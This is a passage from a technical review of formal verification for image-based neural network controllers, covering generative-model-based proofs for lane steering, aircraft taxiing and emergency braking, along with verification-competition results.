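Across all ten pairs of networks, refinement raised the certified radius by 5% to 13% over case splits alone. Runs with refinement took 2 to 18 times as long, partly because the sets being verified were larger. The average gain was always smaller than one step of the search, and the case splits on the ReLUs usually contributed more. Refinement can help more when the classifier's own activations are sigmoids. On one such network with nine layers, it raised the number of images proven robust to small pixel changes from 57 to 96. On the sigmoid networks of the 2021 verification competition, however, α,β-CROWN had already found proofs for 29 of 35 problems, and refinement added only one more.

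The certified radii are also small. Of 100 photographs, the verifier certified 84 against fog at R = 0.1, 64 at 0.2 and 11 at 0.5. Brightness was easier, with 86 still certified at 0.5. But even 0.5 covers little of the prior. With eight standard normal latent variables, fewer than one random draw in 2,000 has all its values within 0.5 of the mean. Since the prior's mean decodes to something like a typical foggy version of the picture, a proof at this radius covers slight variations on one moderate fog, not the full range from clear air to thick fog. Wong and Kolter chose R so that the set would contain the real changes. Wu and colleagues instead report the radii at which the verifier succeeded, and don't say how large R must be to include the foggy pictures in the data.

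Although the title includes "real-world", a program drew the fog onto clear photographs. The networks were also small, with two convolutional layers of three filters each in the photograph classifiers. Wu and colleagues list this limited scale among the method's weaknesses.

Verification can distinguish between classifiers that perform similarly in testing, even at small radii. Two classifiers trained by different methods correctly labelled 78.7% and 79.5% of generated images of sheared digits. At a radius of R = 0.1, the verifier certified 37.0% of the images for the first classifier and 73.8% for the second.

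### Labelled latent regions for a steering network

*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) applies VAEs to a controller with a method called SEVIN. Its decoder generates a whole road scene from eight latent variables, without a clean image as input. "All allowed images" therefore means all the scenes that the decoder generates from a region of latent space, such as the region for left turns, rather than all the generated variants of one given photograph, as in the two earlier studies.

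The autopilot in the driving simulator CARLA drove a car around a custom track while the simulator saved front-camera images and steering values. Parameshwaran and Wang cropped the images to keep the lane markings, reduced them to 80 × 64 grey pixels, and trained a VAE on them. The VAE's prior is a mixture of 16 normal distributions, which lets different kinds of scene form separate clusters. They assigned each image's steering value to its latent point.

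The method builds the region for a range of steering values from latent points whose labels fall in that range and that lie within two standard deviations of the group's mean. It takes the convex hull of these points, the smallest convex set containing them all, which is a polytope (a solid with flat faces). Because the polytope is built from a finite sample, the method enlarges it slightly in every direction, by 0.05 in an example with 1,000 points. It then joins the decoder G to the steering network C, and α,β-CROWN bounds C(G(z)) for all z in the polytope.

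The verification covered five properties. Two "safety" properties require that the steering value is never positive in the region for left turns and never negative in the region for right turns. Three "performance" properties each take the region for one range, [−0.4, −0.1], [−0.1, 0.1] or [0.1, 0.4], and require the output to stay within that range. Both steering networks, NvidiaNet and ResNet18, satisfied all five properties, and each proof took 0.37 to 0.82 seconds.

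To account for changes in the images, Parameshwaran and Wang retrained the VAE on a mixture of clean and altered pictures. According to their table, ResNet18 satisfied every property with brightness changes of up to 40% and failed two of the five at 50%. NvidiaNet failed the [0.1, 0.4] property at both brightness levels they tried, 20% and 40%, and under the stronger of two levels of motion blur. They report more failures under motion blur in the text than in the table. They also ran α,β-CROWN on the two safety properties with bounds on each of the 5,120 pixels instead of the eight latent variables. This took 3.2 to 5.0 seconds, roughly seven to eleven times as long as with the latent variables.

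The proofs depend on the labels being right throughout each polytope. Parameshwaran and Wang state as a lemma that any point between left-turn points decodes to a left-turn image, but their argument assumes that the points in between share the label of the sampled points. If the left-turn points formed a crescent around some right-turn points, their convex hull would include both, and a correct controller would fail the test. The results do suggest that the left and right regions hardly overlap, since a network can satisfy both safety properties on an overlap only by outputting exactly zero there.

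The source of the labels is less clear. The description of the data says the labels are the steering values that the simulator recorded, but the formulas that define the regions use the output of the network under test. If the labels are the network's own outputs, the proof shows only that the network behaves consistently between the labelled images, not that its outputs are right.

To extend their results from decoded scenes to camera images, Parameshwaran and Wang also assume that the network steers almost the same way for an image and for its reconstruction. They aim for a difference of about 1% but report no measurement of it.

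### Proofs over blurred images

A VAE's reconstruction error penalises squared differences, so the decoder minimises it by outputting the average of the images that share a latent point. Suppose one latent point represents two equally common road scenes, one with a bright mark on the left pixel, (1, 0), and one with the mark on the right pixel, (0, 1). The output with the lowest average error is (0.5, 0.5), which is grey in both pixels. Suppose also that the controller computes u = o₁ − o₂, where o₁ and o₂ are the left and right pixel values, and that the property requires u to stay between −0.1 and 0.1. The property holds on the decoder's output, where u is 0, but fails on both real images, where u is 1 or −1.

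Blur also makes verification easier. A blurred image changes less as the latent variables move, so each pixel has a narrower range and the bounds start out tighter. In the extreme case, a decoder ignores its latent variables and always outputs the average training image. The proof then takes a single run of the controller, but provides almost no evidence about how the controller behaves on a real road. The SEVIN decoder has only eight numbers to describe 5,120 pixels, so it must average over details those numbers don't capture, such as small cracks or the exact edge of a shadow. This may be part of the reason its proofs take less than a second. Parameshwaran and Wang plan to reduce the reconstruction error.

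Blur can also produce spurious counterexamples, because a steering network trained on sharp images may respond badly to blurred ones. Parameshwaran and Wang show no images for their failed properties, so it is hard to tell whether the steering network or the decoder caused the failures.

Wong and Kolter say that their models avoid the usual blurriness because they model the change to a picture rather than the picture itself. The decoder can take sharp edges from the clean photograph, but it may still average detail that the weather adds, such as individual snowflakes, into a haze. Relying on the clean photograph also ties each proof to that photograph, so every road scene needs a separate proof.

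### Single images and the closed loop

None of these results proves that a car stays in its lane. The two studies of weather and lighting concern networks that label images, and the SEVIN proofs concern the steering value for a single image. The SEVIN proofs don't model the car's position or motion, and Parameshwaran and Wang leave reachability analysis to future work. The safety properties are weak even as constraints on steering, because a network that always outputs zero satisfies both of them but would drive off the road at the first bend. The performance properties would rule out that network, but they allow both −0.1 and −0.4 for the same image, and a car that steers too little for several steps can still leave its lane.

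A closed-loop proof could not use the SEVIN decoder without changes. Such a proof needs the set of images the camera may deliver when the car is in a given position, such as half a metre left of the centreline. SEVIN's latent regions are labelled with steering values, which do not identify the car's position because two positions that call for the same steering fall into the same region. Akinwande and colleagues write that VAEs and hand-built perception models either miss some of the variation in the camera's images or are intractable to verify in closed loop, but they do not say which problem applies to VAEs. A conditional generator that takes the state as an input at least lets the verifier bound the images for each cell of the state space separately.

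## The aircraft taxiing proof with a conditional GAN

In 2021, Katz and colleagues used a conditional GAN to prove two properties of an image-based controller for a taxiing aircraft. The journal version followed in 2022. In *Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis*, Katz (2023) frames the properties as two questions: whether the controller will ever guide the aircraft off the runway, and whether it will keep the aircraft near the centre. The proofs cover every image that the generator can produce within a chosen latent box.

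### The aircraft, the camera and the steering law

The aircraft is a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. It taxis at 5 m/s along a runway of Grant County International Airport, and a camera on its right wing takes one picture per second. Boeing had already developed a network called TaxiNet for this kind of steering. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. The perception network in the proof originated in Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer's *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020). They gave it as few ReLUs as they could while keeping its estimates accurate, so that a verifier could handle it quickly.

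The camera produces a colour picture of 200 × 360 pixels, or 216,000 numbers, which Julian and colleagues reduce to 128. They crop off the sky and the aircraft's nose, turn the rest into a grey picture of 128 × 256 pixels, and divide that into squares of 16 × 16. They then average the 16 brightest pixels in each square, which keeps thin painted lines visible and gives a picture of 8 × 16 pixels. Finally, they add the same constant to every pixel so that the average brightness is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. This cancels any change that brightens the whole small picture evenly, such as sunshine that raises every pixel by 0.1, but shadows still affect the network's input.

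From the small picture, the perception network, which has 32 ReLUs, estimates the two components of the state: the crosstrack position p, in metres from the centreline (positive on one side and negative on the other), and the heading error θ. A fixed rule turns the estimates p̂ and θ̂ into a steering angle, with all angles in degrees:

φ = −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂.

An aircraft that is 5 m to one side and parallel to the centreline therefore steers 3.7° back towards it. The law of motion is

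p′ = p + v Δt sin θ,
θ′ = θ + (v/L) Δt tan φ,

where v is the speed of 5 m/s, L is the distance of 5 m between the front and back wheels, and Δt is 0.05 s. (The second equation gives the change of heading in radians.) The controller chooses a new steering angle once per second and holds it for 20 of these small updates.

With exact estimates, this would be an easy control problem. Applying the equations repeatedly shows that an aircraft starting 10 m from the centreline and parallel to it would be about 0.24 m away after 16 seconds. But the perception network's estimates have errors that depend on the picture, and the proof has to bound the effect of these errors.

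### A generator that a verifier can handle

Katz and colleagues collected 10,000 images from a 200-metre stretch of the runway, each labelled with its p and θ. Two images with the same p and θ can still differ. For example, if they come from different points along the runway, the dashes of the centreline appear in different places. The generator has two latent variables to represent such differences.

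Katz and colleagues first trained a deep convolutional GAN, a common design in which the generator enlarges a small, coarse grid of numbers into a picture through convolutional layers. It produced good images, but the verification tools needed a plain network of fully connected layers with ReLUs. There are two ways to get such a network, and they tried both.

Training the plain network against a discriminator from the start is the direct approach, but the network collapsed to a few images. Adversarial training rewards a generator when each image looks real for the given state, and a generator can get much of that reward by ignoring its latent variables and producing one convincing image per state.

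The other way is distillation, which trains a small network to copy a large one. The convolutional generator produces images for many combinations of state and latent variables, and the small network learns to output the same image from the same four numbers. The small network has a specific target for every latent point, so it makes errors if its output doesn't depend on the latent variables. Its images can still be no more varied than the generator's.

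The distilled network has four layers of 256 ReLUs and an output for each of the 128 pixels. Akinwande and colleagues count 232,000 parameters in it and 2.76 million in the convolutional generator. They compared both with simulator images that neither had trained on and found a root-mean-square error of 0.0407 for the distilled network and 0.0414 for the original, so the smaller network was no less accurate by this measure. However, an average error doesn't show whether the distilled network kept the full variety of images. Differences between the two generators do not weaken the proof itself, because the verifier uses only the distilled network.

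For the proof, Katz and colleagues narrowed the range of both latent variables from [−1, 1] to [−0.8, 0.8] because of the artifacts near the ends. The smaller box has 64% of the original area. Narrowing the range excludes some images and also makes the theorem easier to prove, since the steering angle varies less over a smaller box.

### Bounding the steering angle in one cell

Cai and colleagues later re-ran the proof to compare it with their own. They give the grid as 128 × 128 equal cells, with p from −11 m to 11 m and θ from −30° to 30°, so each cell is about 0.17 m wide and 0.47° high. The runway ends at 10 m on either side, so the grid extends 1 m past each edge.

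For each cell, the verifier must find the smallest and largest steering angles that the controller can output. It searches over the two state components within the cell and the two latent variables within the whole latent box. The steering rule is a weighted sum, so it becomes the last layer of the joined network. Two searches per cell make 32,768 in total.

Katz and colleagues compute the bounds with DeepZ, a zonotope method. Weighted sums leave its formulas exact. At a ReLU whose input x may be negative or positive, DeepZ encloses the bent line between two parallel straight ones. If x lies in [−1, 3], for example, the output lies between 0.75x and 0.75x + 0.75, so DeepZ writes it as

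0.75x + 0.375 + 0.375c,

where c is a new unknown between −1 and 1. The output remains tied to x, but at x = 0 the formula allows anything from 0 to 0.75, while the true output is 0. If the input can only be positive or only negative, the ReLU is a straight line and there is no error.

Branch and bound removes most of the remaining looseness. To find the maximum steering angle, the program uses DeepZ to compute an upper bound for the whole four-dimensional box. It also runs the network at some point in the box, which gives an angle the controller actually outputs. The maximum lies between these two numbers. If they are too far apart, the program splits the box, bounds each part separately, and keeps splitting the part with the highest upper bound. In smaller boxes, fewer ReLUs have inputs of both signs, so the bounds are tighter. The program stops when the gap is small enough and returns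 the upper bound, which is safe to use even if it is slightly too high. The search for the minimum angle works the same way with the directions reversed.

### From a cell to its successors

The proof then converts the bounds on the steering angle into bounds on the next state. Both equations of motion are monotone in the relevant range. A larger heading error gives a larger next position, and a larger heading error or steering angle gives a larger next heading error. The largest next heading error therefore comes from the largest heading error in the cell and the largest steering angle, and the smallest comes from the two smallest values. The same method bounds the next position.

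For the cell with p from 4.98 m to 5.16 m and θ from 0° to 0.47°, exact estimates would give steering angles between −4.02° and −3.69°. Suppose that errors on the generated images widen this range to [−4.5°, −3.2°]. (These two figures are illustrative and do not come from the study.) The tangent of 3.2° is 0.0559, so in one second the heading falls by at least 0.0559 radians, or 3.20°. The greatest next heading is 0.47° − 3.20° = −2.73°. The tangent of 4.5° gives a fall of at most 4.51°, so the least next heading is 0° − 4.51° = −4.51°.

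The change in position is the sum of 20 steps of 0.25 sin θ metres. In the highest case, the heading starts at 0.47° and drops by 0.16° per step, and the aircraft moves 0.09 m towards the centreline. In the lowest case, the heading starts at 0° and drops by 0.23° per step, and the aircraft moves 0.19 m. The next position lies between 4.98 − 0.19 and 5.16 − 0.09, which gives 4.80 m to 5.06 m when calculated from the unrounded inputs. The position and heading ranges form a rectangle, and the program marks every grid cell it touches as a successor.

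| Estimates | Steering angle | Heading after 1 s | Position after 1 s | Successor cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | −4.02° to −3.69° | −4.03° to −3.22° | 4.82 m to 5.04 m | 6 |
| With the assumed errors | −4.5° to −3.2° | −4.51° to −2.73° | 4.80 m to 5.06 m | 15 |

Image variation more than doubles the number of successors in this example, but the analysis also loses precision in two other ways. One is rounding to the grid. The rectangle in the second row has the area of about six cells but touches 15, and in the next step the analysis treats every state in those 15 cells as reachable.

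The other loss occurs even with exact estimates. The strongest steering, −4.02°, occurs at the corner of the cell where p and θ are both greatest. The monotone bounds combine it with the least θ, although no aircraft can have both values of θ at once. The true range of the next heading is about −3.82° to −3.43°, half as wide as the range in the first row. Cai and colleagues later worked on avoiding these losses. In their re-run, the original method gave one cell 18 successors after one second and 55 after two.

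### Staying on the runway

Once every cell has a list of successors, the network is no longer needed. Both proofs are simple recursions on a finite graph of the 16,384 cells, with an arrow from each cell to each of its successors.

The first proof works backwards from failure. Let U₀ contain every cell with a state more than 10 m from the centreline. Then repeat

Uₖ₊₁ = Uₖ plus every cell that has a successor in Uₖ

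until nothing changes. This must happen eventually, because each round adds at least one cell or ends the process, and the number of cells is finite. All successors of a cell outside the final set are outside it too, and so are their successors. An aircraft that starts in such a cell therefore never enters U₀, no matter how long it taxis. The latent variables may take any values in the box at every step, so the proof covers every sequence of generated images, including sequences in which the picture changes implausibly from one second to the next.

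Katz and colleagues proved in this way that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway from a large central region of the grid. The inconclusive cells are at the edges of the runway, and many are inconclusive because the steering rule fails there even with exact estimates. At p = 9.5 m and θ = 20°, for example, the aircraft is close to the edge and pointing away from the centre. The rule steers back by 15.8°, but the aircraft still leaves the runway, reaching about 10.6 m within a second. A better generator or tighter bounds would not make this state safe with the same steering rule.

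Other inconclusive cells may be safe, because the recursion adds a cell to U if even one of its successors is in U, and the example above shows that many successors can be artificial. Simulating the aircraft from an inconclusive cell can show that the cell is unsafe, by finding a run that leaves the runway, but it can't prove that the cell is safe.

### Converging to the centre

The second proof works forwards. It starts with all cells that overlap the region from −10 m to 10 m and from −10° to 10°, and repeatedly replaces this set with the set of all its successors. Katz and colleagues found that the set shrinks towards the centre of the runway and converges within 16 seconds. Once the set equals its set of successors, it no longer changes, so this finite computation also gives a result without a time limit.

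Cai and colleagues started their re-run from the same region but reported convergence after 22 seconds. The difference may come from the rule for deciding when the set has stopped changing. The final set had 661 cells, about 4% of the grid. In both cases, the aircraft ends up near the centreline and stays there, wherever it starts in the region.

An aircraft that converges to the centre may still leave the runway first. The starting region includes the state p = 9.9 m, θ = 10°. From there, even with exact estimates, the aircraft is off the runway one second later, at about 10.3 m, before it returns. Showing that an aircraft both stays on the runway and reaches the centre requires both proofs, and the starting state must be in the region that the backward recursion proved safe.

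The forward analysis converges, even though each cell can have 15 or more successors, because the controller pulls neighbouring states together. With exact estimates, deviations from the centreline eventually shrink by roughly a quarter per second. The successors of neighbouring cells overlap heavily, so the total number of cells falls as long as the set is large. Near the centre, the pull is weaker, and rounding to whole cells offsets it. The set stops shrinking when the two effects balance, so part of its final size is due to the grid rather than the aircraft.

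This balance can fail. Cai and colleagues doubled the width and height of the cells and started from a slightly smaller region, within 9 m of the centreline. The reachable set computed by the original method then extended beyond the runway after 3 seconds. They also tried a controller with less training, which returned the aircraft to the centre more slowly, and after 15 seconds the original method could no longer prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. In both experiments, a tighter analysis of the same system still proved this. The original proof therefore depends partly on a fine grid and a controller that corrects errors quickly.

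### Simulated evidence and missing images

Katz and colleagues proved their results for a system made up of the distilled generator, the perception network, the steering rule and the two equations of motion. They also ran simulations, which are useful for spotting mistakes and judging how loose the reachable sets are. But each run covers only one starting state and one sequence of images, so the simulations add nothing to the guarantee.

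Simulation is the only evidence for images the generator cannot produce. Before the proof, Julian and colleagues ran their controller in X-Plane 400 times, with the simulator's own images, under four cloud conditions and at random times between 9 am and 3 pm. The aircraft started up to 5 m from the centreline and up to 20° off course. After 20 seconds, its average distance from the centreline was 0.29 m and the largest was 1.015 m. These runs cover more kinds of weather and light than the proof. They also use X-Plane's model of the aircraft, whereas the two equations in the proof leave out wind, sliding tyres and any delay in the steering. However, the steering rule then had slightly different constants, and 400 successful runs can easily miss a rare failure.

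The generator's training images come from one 200-metre stretch of one runway, and they leave out other weather and other times of day. The proof therefore doesn't cover a runway with different markings, long evening shadows or a wet surface. At 5 m/s, the aircraft leaves this stretch after 40 seconds, so the claim that it stays on the runway forever depends on the rest of the runway looking like the part in the training data. The study also uses no real photographs, because the camera that the generator replaces is simulated.

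The images also leave out sensor noise, which matters for this controller. Julian and colleagues looked for small disturbances of the 128 pixels that would drive the aircraft off the taxiway. Each second, a verifier called Marabou computed the disturbance of a given size that changed the steering most, and a search program chose the direction of the change. When every pixel could change by at most 0.027, on a scale from 0 to 1, the search found no failure. At 0.028, about seven of 256 brightness levels, the disturbances drove the aircraft off the taxiway in 26 steps, and at 0.04 in 11 steps. In one run, they turned the aircraft first to the right and then sharply to the left. The disturbances were most effective when the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two dashes. When it crossed at a dash, the same disturbances did not drive it off the taxiway.

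These are worst-case disturbances. When Julian and colleagues instead tried 5,000 random disturbances per picture, with a limit of 0.035, and used the most harmful one, the aircraft never went more than 5 m from the centreline. Random noise can still prevent the aircraft from reaching the centre. *SAVER* (2024), which presents a toolbox for statistical checks of neural networks, used the same steering rule and added Gaussian noise to every pixel. The aircraft started 5 m from the centreline at an angle of 10° and taxied 100 m in 20 seconds. According to the toolbox's check of 381 samples, the aircraft could not get within 1 m of the centreline with a likelihood of at least 90%. With exact estimates, it would have been well within 1 m.

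The proof doesn't cover these cases, because adding independent noise to each pixel, however weak, almost always gives an image that the generator can't produce. Adding a small, bounded unknown to each pixel between the generator and the perception network would extend the proof to noise within that bound. But the verifier would then have 132 inputs instead of four, and branch and bound could no longer split all of them.

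## The emergency braking proof and the joining of several control steps

Every step of the taxiing analysis adds states that the aircraft cannot reach, and the proof succeeds only because a fine grid and a quick controller keep this excess small. Cai and colleagues trace the excess to two causes, which they call one-step error and multi-step error, and change the analysis to reduce both. They then apply it to a car that brakes for a stopped vehicle, with convolutional and transformer layers in the closed loop. They describe this as the first attempt to compute reachable sets for a closed loop with such layers. In a 2023 competition for closed-loop verification tools, most networks had only a few dozen neurons.

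### Two sources of extra states

One-step error arises within a single control step, in part because state and steering angle are bounded separately. In the earlier example of an aircraft about 5 m from the centreline, these separate bounds doubled the range of headings. The original method adds further error by enclosing the next states in a rectangle, since the true set usually has slanted or curved sides.

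Multi-step error arises between steps, when the method replaces the rectangle with all the grid cells it touches. Suppose the state is a single number that follows s′ = 0.9s at each step, and the cells have width 1. A state that starts in [2, 3] lies in [1.8, 2.7] after one step. This range touches two cells, so the analysis continues from [1, 3]. After the second step it gives [0.9, 2.7], which touches three cells, whereas the true range is [1.62, 2.43], which touches two.

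The bounds for each step are exact here, so rounding causes all of the excess. The excess also persists, because the cell [2, 3] is one of its own successors. The analysis therefore never shows that the state leaves this cell, even though every state has dropped below 2 after four steps.

### Composing the dynamics with the networks

To reduce one-step error, Cai and colleagues join the law of motion D to the generator G and the controller C. The result is one function from the current state and latent variables to the next state,

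F(s, z) = D(s, C(G(s, z))).

A verifier that bounds F directly can take into account that the same s determines both the action and the starting point of the motion. There are two ways to do this, and each suits different networks.

One way is to append the law of motion to the network as an extra layer and run α,β-CROWN on the whole chain. Bound propagation works for large networks and many kinds of layer, but the tool also has to bound the law of motion. This failed for the aircraft because the heading depends on the tangent of the steering angle, and α,β-CROWN starts from rough bounds that it tightens later. If the first rough range for the angle extends past 90°, the tangent has no finite bound to tighten. The real steering angles are far smaller, staying within about 21° everywhere on the grid when the estimates are exact.

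The other way uses the tool nnenum, which represents sets of states as star sets. A star set is a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, like a zonotope, but with linear inequalities that restrict the unknowns. These inequalities let nnenum handle a ReLU exactly. If the input to a ReLU can have either sign, nnenum splits the set in two, adds the inequality "input at least 0" to one part and "input at most 0" to the other, and continues with both. Each final piece gives the state and the steering angle as formulas in the same unknowns, which preserves the dependence between them.

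The sine and tangent in the law of motion are still curved. Cai and colleagues replace each with a straight line and add an interval that covers the largest possible error. Around a central steering angle φ*, for example,

tan φ ≈ tan φ* + (1 + tan²φ*)(φ − φ*).

The paper gives the slope as tan²φ* alone, presumably a misprint. If the steering angle lies between −4.5° and −3.2°, the approximation causes an error of less than 0.001° in the heading after one second.

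Exact splitting requires a network that uses only ReLUs and is not too large, because the number of pieces can grow very quickly. The taxiing chain, with eight fully connected layers, meets these conditions. The braking networks do not, because they are much larger and contain curved functions. The car's law of motion is linear, however, so it can be added as a layer without difficulty.

### Unrolling several steps

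Composition does nothing about rounding. To round less often, Cai and colleagues connect several copies of F in a row. For two steps, the verifier bounds

F(F(s, z₁), z₂)

and converts the result to cells only at the end. In the example with s′ = 0.9s, joining four steps gives the range [1.31, 1.97], which lies entirely within the cell [1, 2]. The analysis then finds that the state has left its starting cell.

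Each copy has its own latent variables, because the surroundings may change between images. The taxiing chain therefore has four inputs for one step and six for two. The braking chain has four latent variables per step and two state components, which gives 14 inputs for three steps. As in the original proof, successive images need not form a plausible sequence.

A proof that covers only every second or third step could miss a brief failure in between, such as the aircraft leaving the runway after one second and returning after two. When the program joins m steps, it therefore also computes the sets after 1, 2, and so on up to m − 1 steps from the same starting cells. The backward analysis, which identifies safe cells, needs a similar precaution. With three steps joined, it could miss a crash at step 7, which is two jumps of three steps plus one more step. The program therefore first marks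 every cell that can reach a failure within one or two steps, then works backwards from the marked cells in jumps of three.

### The taxiing proof again

Cai and colleagues first compared the methods on one cell of the taxiing grid. Composition reduced the number of successors after one second from 18 to 13. They then ran the forward analysis with the same starting region, grid and latent box as the original proof.

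| Analysis | Successors of one cell after 2 s | Cells at convergence | Time to convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 55 | 661 | 22 s |
| Composition, one step at a time | 40 | 383 | 22 s |
| Composition, two steps joined | 25 | 240 | 26 s |

Cai and colleagues do not explain why the original method took longer here than the 16 seconds of the original study.

The original method's final set is about 175% larger than the two-step method's (661 versus 240), so the two-step method makes the set about 64% smaller. The study's conclusion gives the reduction as 175%, which is impossible because a set cannot shrink by more than 100%.

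The original proof already showed that the aircraft converges to the centre, so the smaller final set only tightens a known result. The benefit is clearer in the two harder versions of the problem, where the original method fails. On the coarser grid, one-step composition also failed, and only the two-step method showed that the aircraft stays on the runway. Coarse cells make rounding worse, which composition alone does not address. With the less-trained controller, one-step composition was enough.

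The two-step analysis is more precise but takes much longer. Summed over all machines, it took 3,955 hours for the taxiing grid, or about 14 minutes per cell, compared with 51 hours for the one-step analysis. Cai and colleagues did not try three steps.

### A car that brakes from camera images

The state of the braking system is the distance d to a stopped vehicle ahead, from 0 to 60 m, and the car's speed v, from 0 to 30 m/s. The car must stop before d reaches zero. In each control step of Δt = 0.05 s,

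d′ = d − vΔt and v′ = v − aΔt,

where a is the deceleration. The study gives it as a = 0.009u + 0.0042, with u the braking force that the controller chooses. The controller's last layer limits u to the range from 0 to 1, so a could not exceed 0.0132. In metres per second squared, that would mean a stopping distance of 34 km from 30 m/s. The constants must therefore refer to rescaled quantities, and readers cannot rebuild the system from the printed formula alone.

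The generator produces a 32 × 32 pixel image from the distance and four latent variables. The car's speed doesn't affect the image. The controller estimates the distance from the image, combines the estimate with the speed, and outputs the braking force. Cai and colleagues built two versions of this system. The convolutional version uses grey images and has eight convolutional layers in the generator and controller together. The transformer version uses colour images, which have 24 times as many pixel values as the images in the taxiing system. It has 22 convolutional layers and two attention layers, which relate distant parts of the image to one another.

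The proofs restrict each latent variable to within 0.01 of zero, although the generator is designed for values drawn from a standard normal distribution. They therefore cover far less of the generator's range of images than the taxiing proof does.

The state grid has 100 × 100 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s. The program first runs simulations to see which rows and columns of cells the next states fall in, then uses α,β-CROWN to try to prove that no next state lies outside them. If the proof fails, the program widens the range by another row or column and tries again. It doesn't look for the tightest possible bounds on the next state because the analysis rounds to whole cells.

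To find out how many cells could be safe, Cai and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations from random points in each cell, again with generated images. In the convolutional version, they found 3,463 unsafe cells. Of the remaining 6,537, the backward analysis proved none safe with one step, 384 with two and 2,669 with three. The three-step analysis therefore left 3,868 cells that were neither proved safe nor found unsafe.

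### Why one step at a time proves nothing

The one-step analysis surprisingly fails even for some states that are obviously harmless. In the cell with the largest distance and the lowest speed, the car is at least 59.4 m from the obstacle and moves at no more than 0.3 m/s. Without braking, it would take more than three minutes to reach the obstacle.

In one step, though, this car moves up to 1.5 cm towards the obstacle, so a car at the edge of the cell nearest the obstacle enters the next cell. Rounding then allows it to be anywhere in that cell, including at its near edge, so the same thing can happen at the next step. After 99 steps, or about five seconds, the car in the analysis has crossed the whole grid and may hit the obstacle.

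Braking prevents this drift only if the car loses enough speed before the next rounding. If the fastest car in a cell loses less than 0.3 m/s, the height of the cell, its new speed stays in the same row and rounding restores the speed it lost. Losing 0.3 m/s in a step of 0.05 s takes a deceleration of 6 m/s², which is hard braking for a car that is barely moving and has 60 m of free road. Other cells also fail because a car that starts in them passes through the lowest row of speeds as it slows to a stop.

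Joining two steps halves the required deceleration to 3 m/s², and joining three reduces it to 2 m/s². Dividing the speed axis more finely should also reduce it but would require more cells. Cai and colleagues do not report such a run.

### Slower controllers are easier to verify

A controller that acts less often also gives the car more time to slow down between roundings, so Cai and colleagues repeated the analysis with the controller running at 10 Hz and 5 Hz instead of 20 Hz. The car became slightly less safe, with the number of cells found unsafe in simulation rising to 3,521 at 10 Hz and 3,617 at 5 Hz. But the number of cells with a proof rose much more, which is clear when the results are arranged by the time between roundings.

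| Time between roundings | Control rate | Steps joined | Cells proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 20 Hz | 1 | 0 |
| 0.10 s | 20 Hz | 2 | 384 |
| 0.10 s | 10 Hz | 1 | 390 |
| 0.15 s | 20 Hz | 3 | 2,669 |
| 0.20 s | 10 Hz | 2 | 2,892 |
| 0.20 s | 5 Hz | 1 | 2,859 |
| 0.30 s | 10 Hz | 3 | 5,739 |
| 0.40 s | 5 Hz | 2 | 5,883 |
| 0.60 s | 5 Hz | 3 | 6,035 |

(The study's appendix swaps the labels for 5 Hz and 20 Hz. The percentages in its main text match the labels used here.)

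Rows with the same time between roundings have almost the same result, whether that time comes from a slower controller or from joining more steps. So the number of cells that get a proof depends much more on the grid than on any looseness in α,β-CROWN's bounds. With three steps joined, 38.7% of all cells remain open at 20 Hz, 7.4% at 10 Hz and 3.5% at 5 Hz.

However, proving a cell safe for the 5 Hz controller does not prove it safe for the 20 Hz controller, even if the faster controller is probably safer there. An engineer could choose the slower controller because it is easier to verify, but would then have to accept the additional unsafe cells.

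The transformer version, at 10 Hz, gave nearly the same results as the convolutional one. Simulations found 3,517 unsafe cells, and the analysis proved 390, 2,890 and 5,707 cells safe with one, two and three steps joined. With three steps, 7.8% of cells were neither proved safe nor found unsafe, and the larger network increased the computation time to 3,609 hours, compared with 374 for the convolutional version.

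With bound propagation, joining three steps for the convolutional car took three times as long as analysing one, while joining two steps of the taxiing system with exact star sets took 77 times as long. Joining steps therefore adds less time with bound propagation, though the comparison is rough because the machines and systems differed. Cai and colleagues report that joining more than three steps becomes impractical. Adding state variables is another obstacle. If the braking car had a third one, also divided into 100 parts, the grid would have a million cells. At the same speed per cell, the three-step analysis would take more than four years on one machine.

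### The generator benchmark in the verification competition

Cai and Bak, together with Arjomandbigdeli, also turned generated images of a car on the road into a benchmark for the annual verification competition. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) already lists it and explains that it was created because earlier benchmarks consisted of networks that interpret inputs and neglected networks that generate images.

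The benchmark joins a conditional GAN's generator to its discriminator. The generator takes a distance and four latent variables and produces an image of a vehicle at that distance. The discriminator outputs a score for how real the image looks and an estimate of the distance. Each problem restricts the five inputs to small ranges. The task is to determine whether the distance estimate always stays within a slightly wider range around the same central distance. Eight networks, some convolutional and some with transformer layers, produce images of 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels.

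With no controller and no motion, a proof concerns a single pass through the networks. It shows that the generator and the discriminator agree about the distance. Because the two were trained together, they may make the same mistake and both accept an image in which the vehicle is too close. If they disagree, the counterexample doesn't show which is wrong.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The competition also includes LinearizeNN, a benchmark that Arjomandbigdeli and Bak built from the taxiing chain of Katz and colleagues. In each of its 60 problems, a verifier must determine whether the chain's output stays within a given margin of a linear formula, with the latent variables again between −0.8 and 0.8.

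| Tool | Generator benchmark: proofs | Generator benchmark: counterexamples | Generator benchmark: solved, of 21 | Taxiing benchmark: solved, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 8 | 12 | 20 | 60 |
| Vibecheck | 8 | 12 | 20 | 60 |
| PyRAT | 8 | 11 | 19 | 60 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 12 | 16 | 60 |
| NNV | 0 | 11 | 11 | 60 |
| CORA | 0 | 7 | 7 | 60 |
| n2v | 0 | 6 | 6 | 54 |
| nnenum | 0 | 1 | 1 | 60 |

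Wehbe and Bak recently created Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It came second overall, behind α,β-CROWN.

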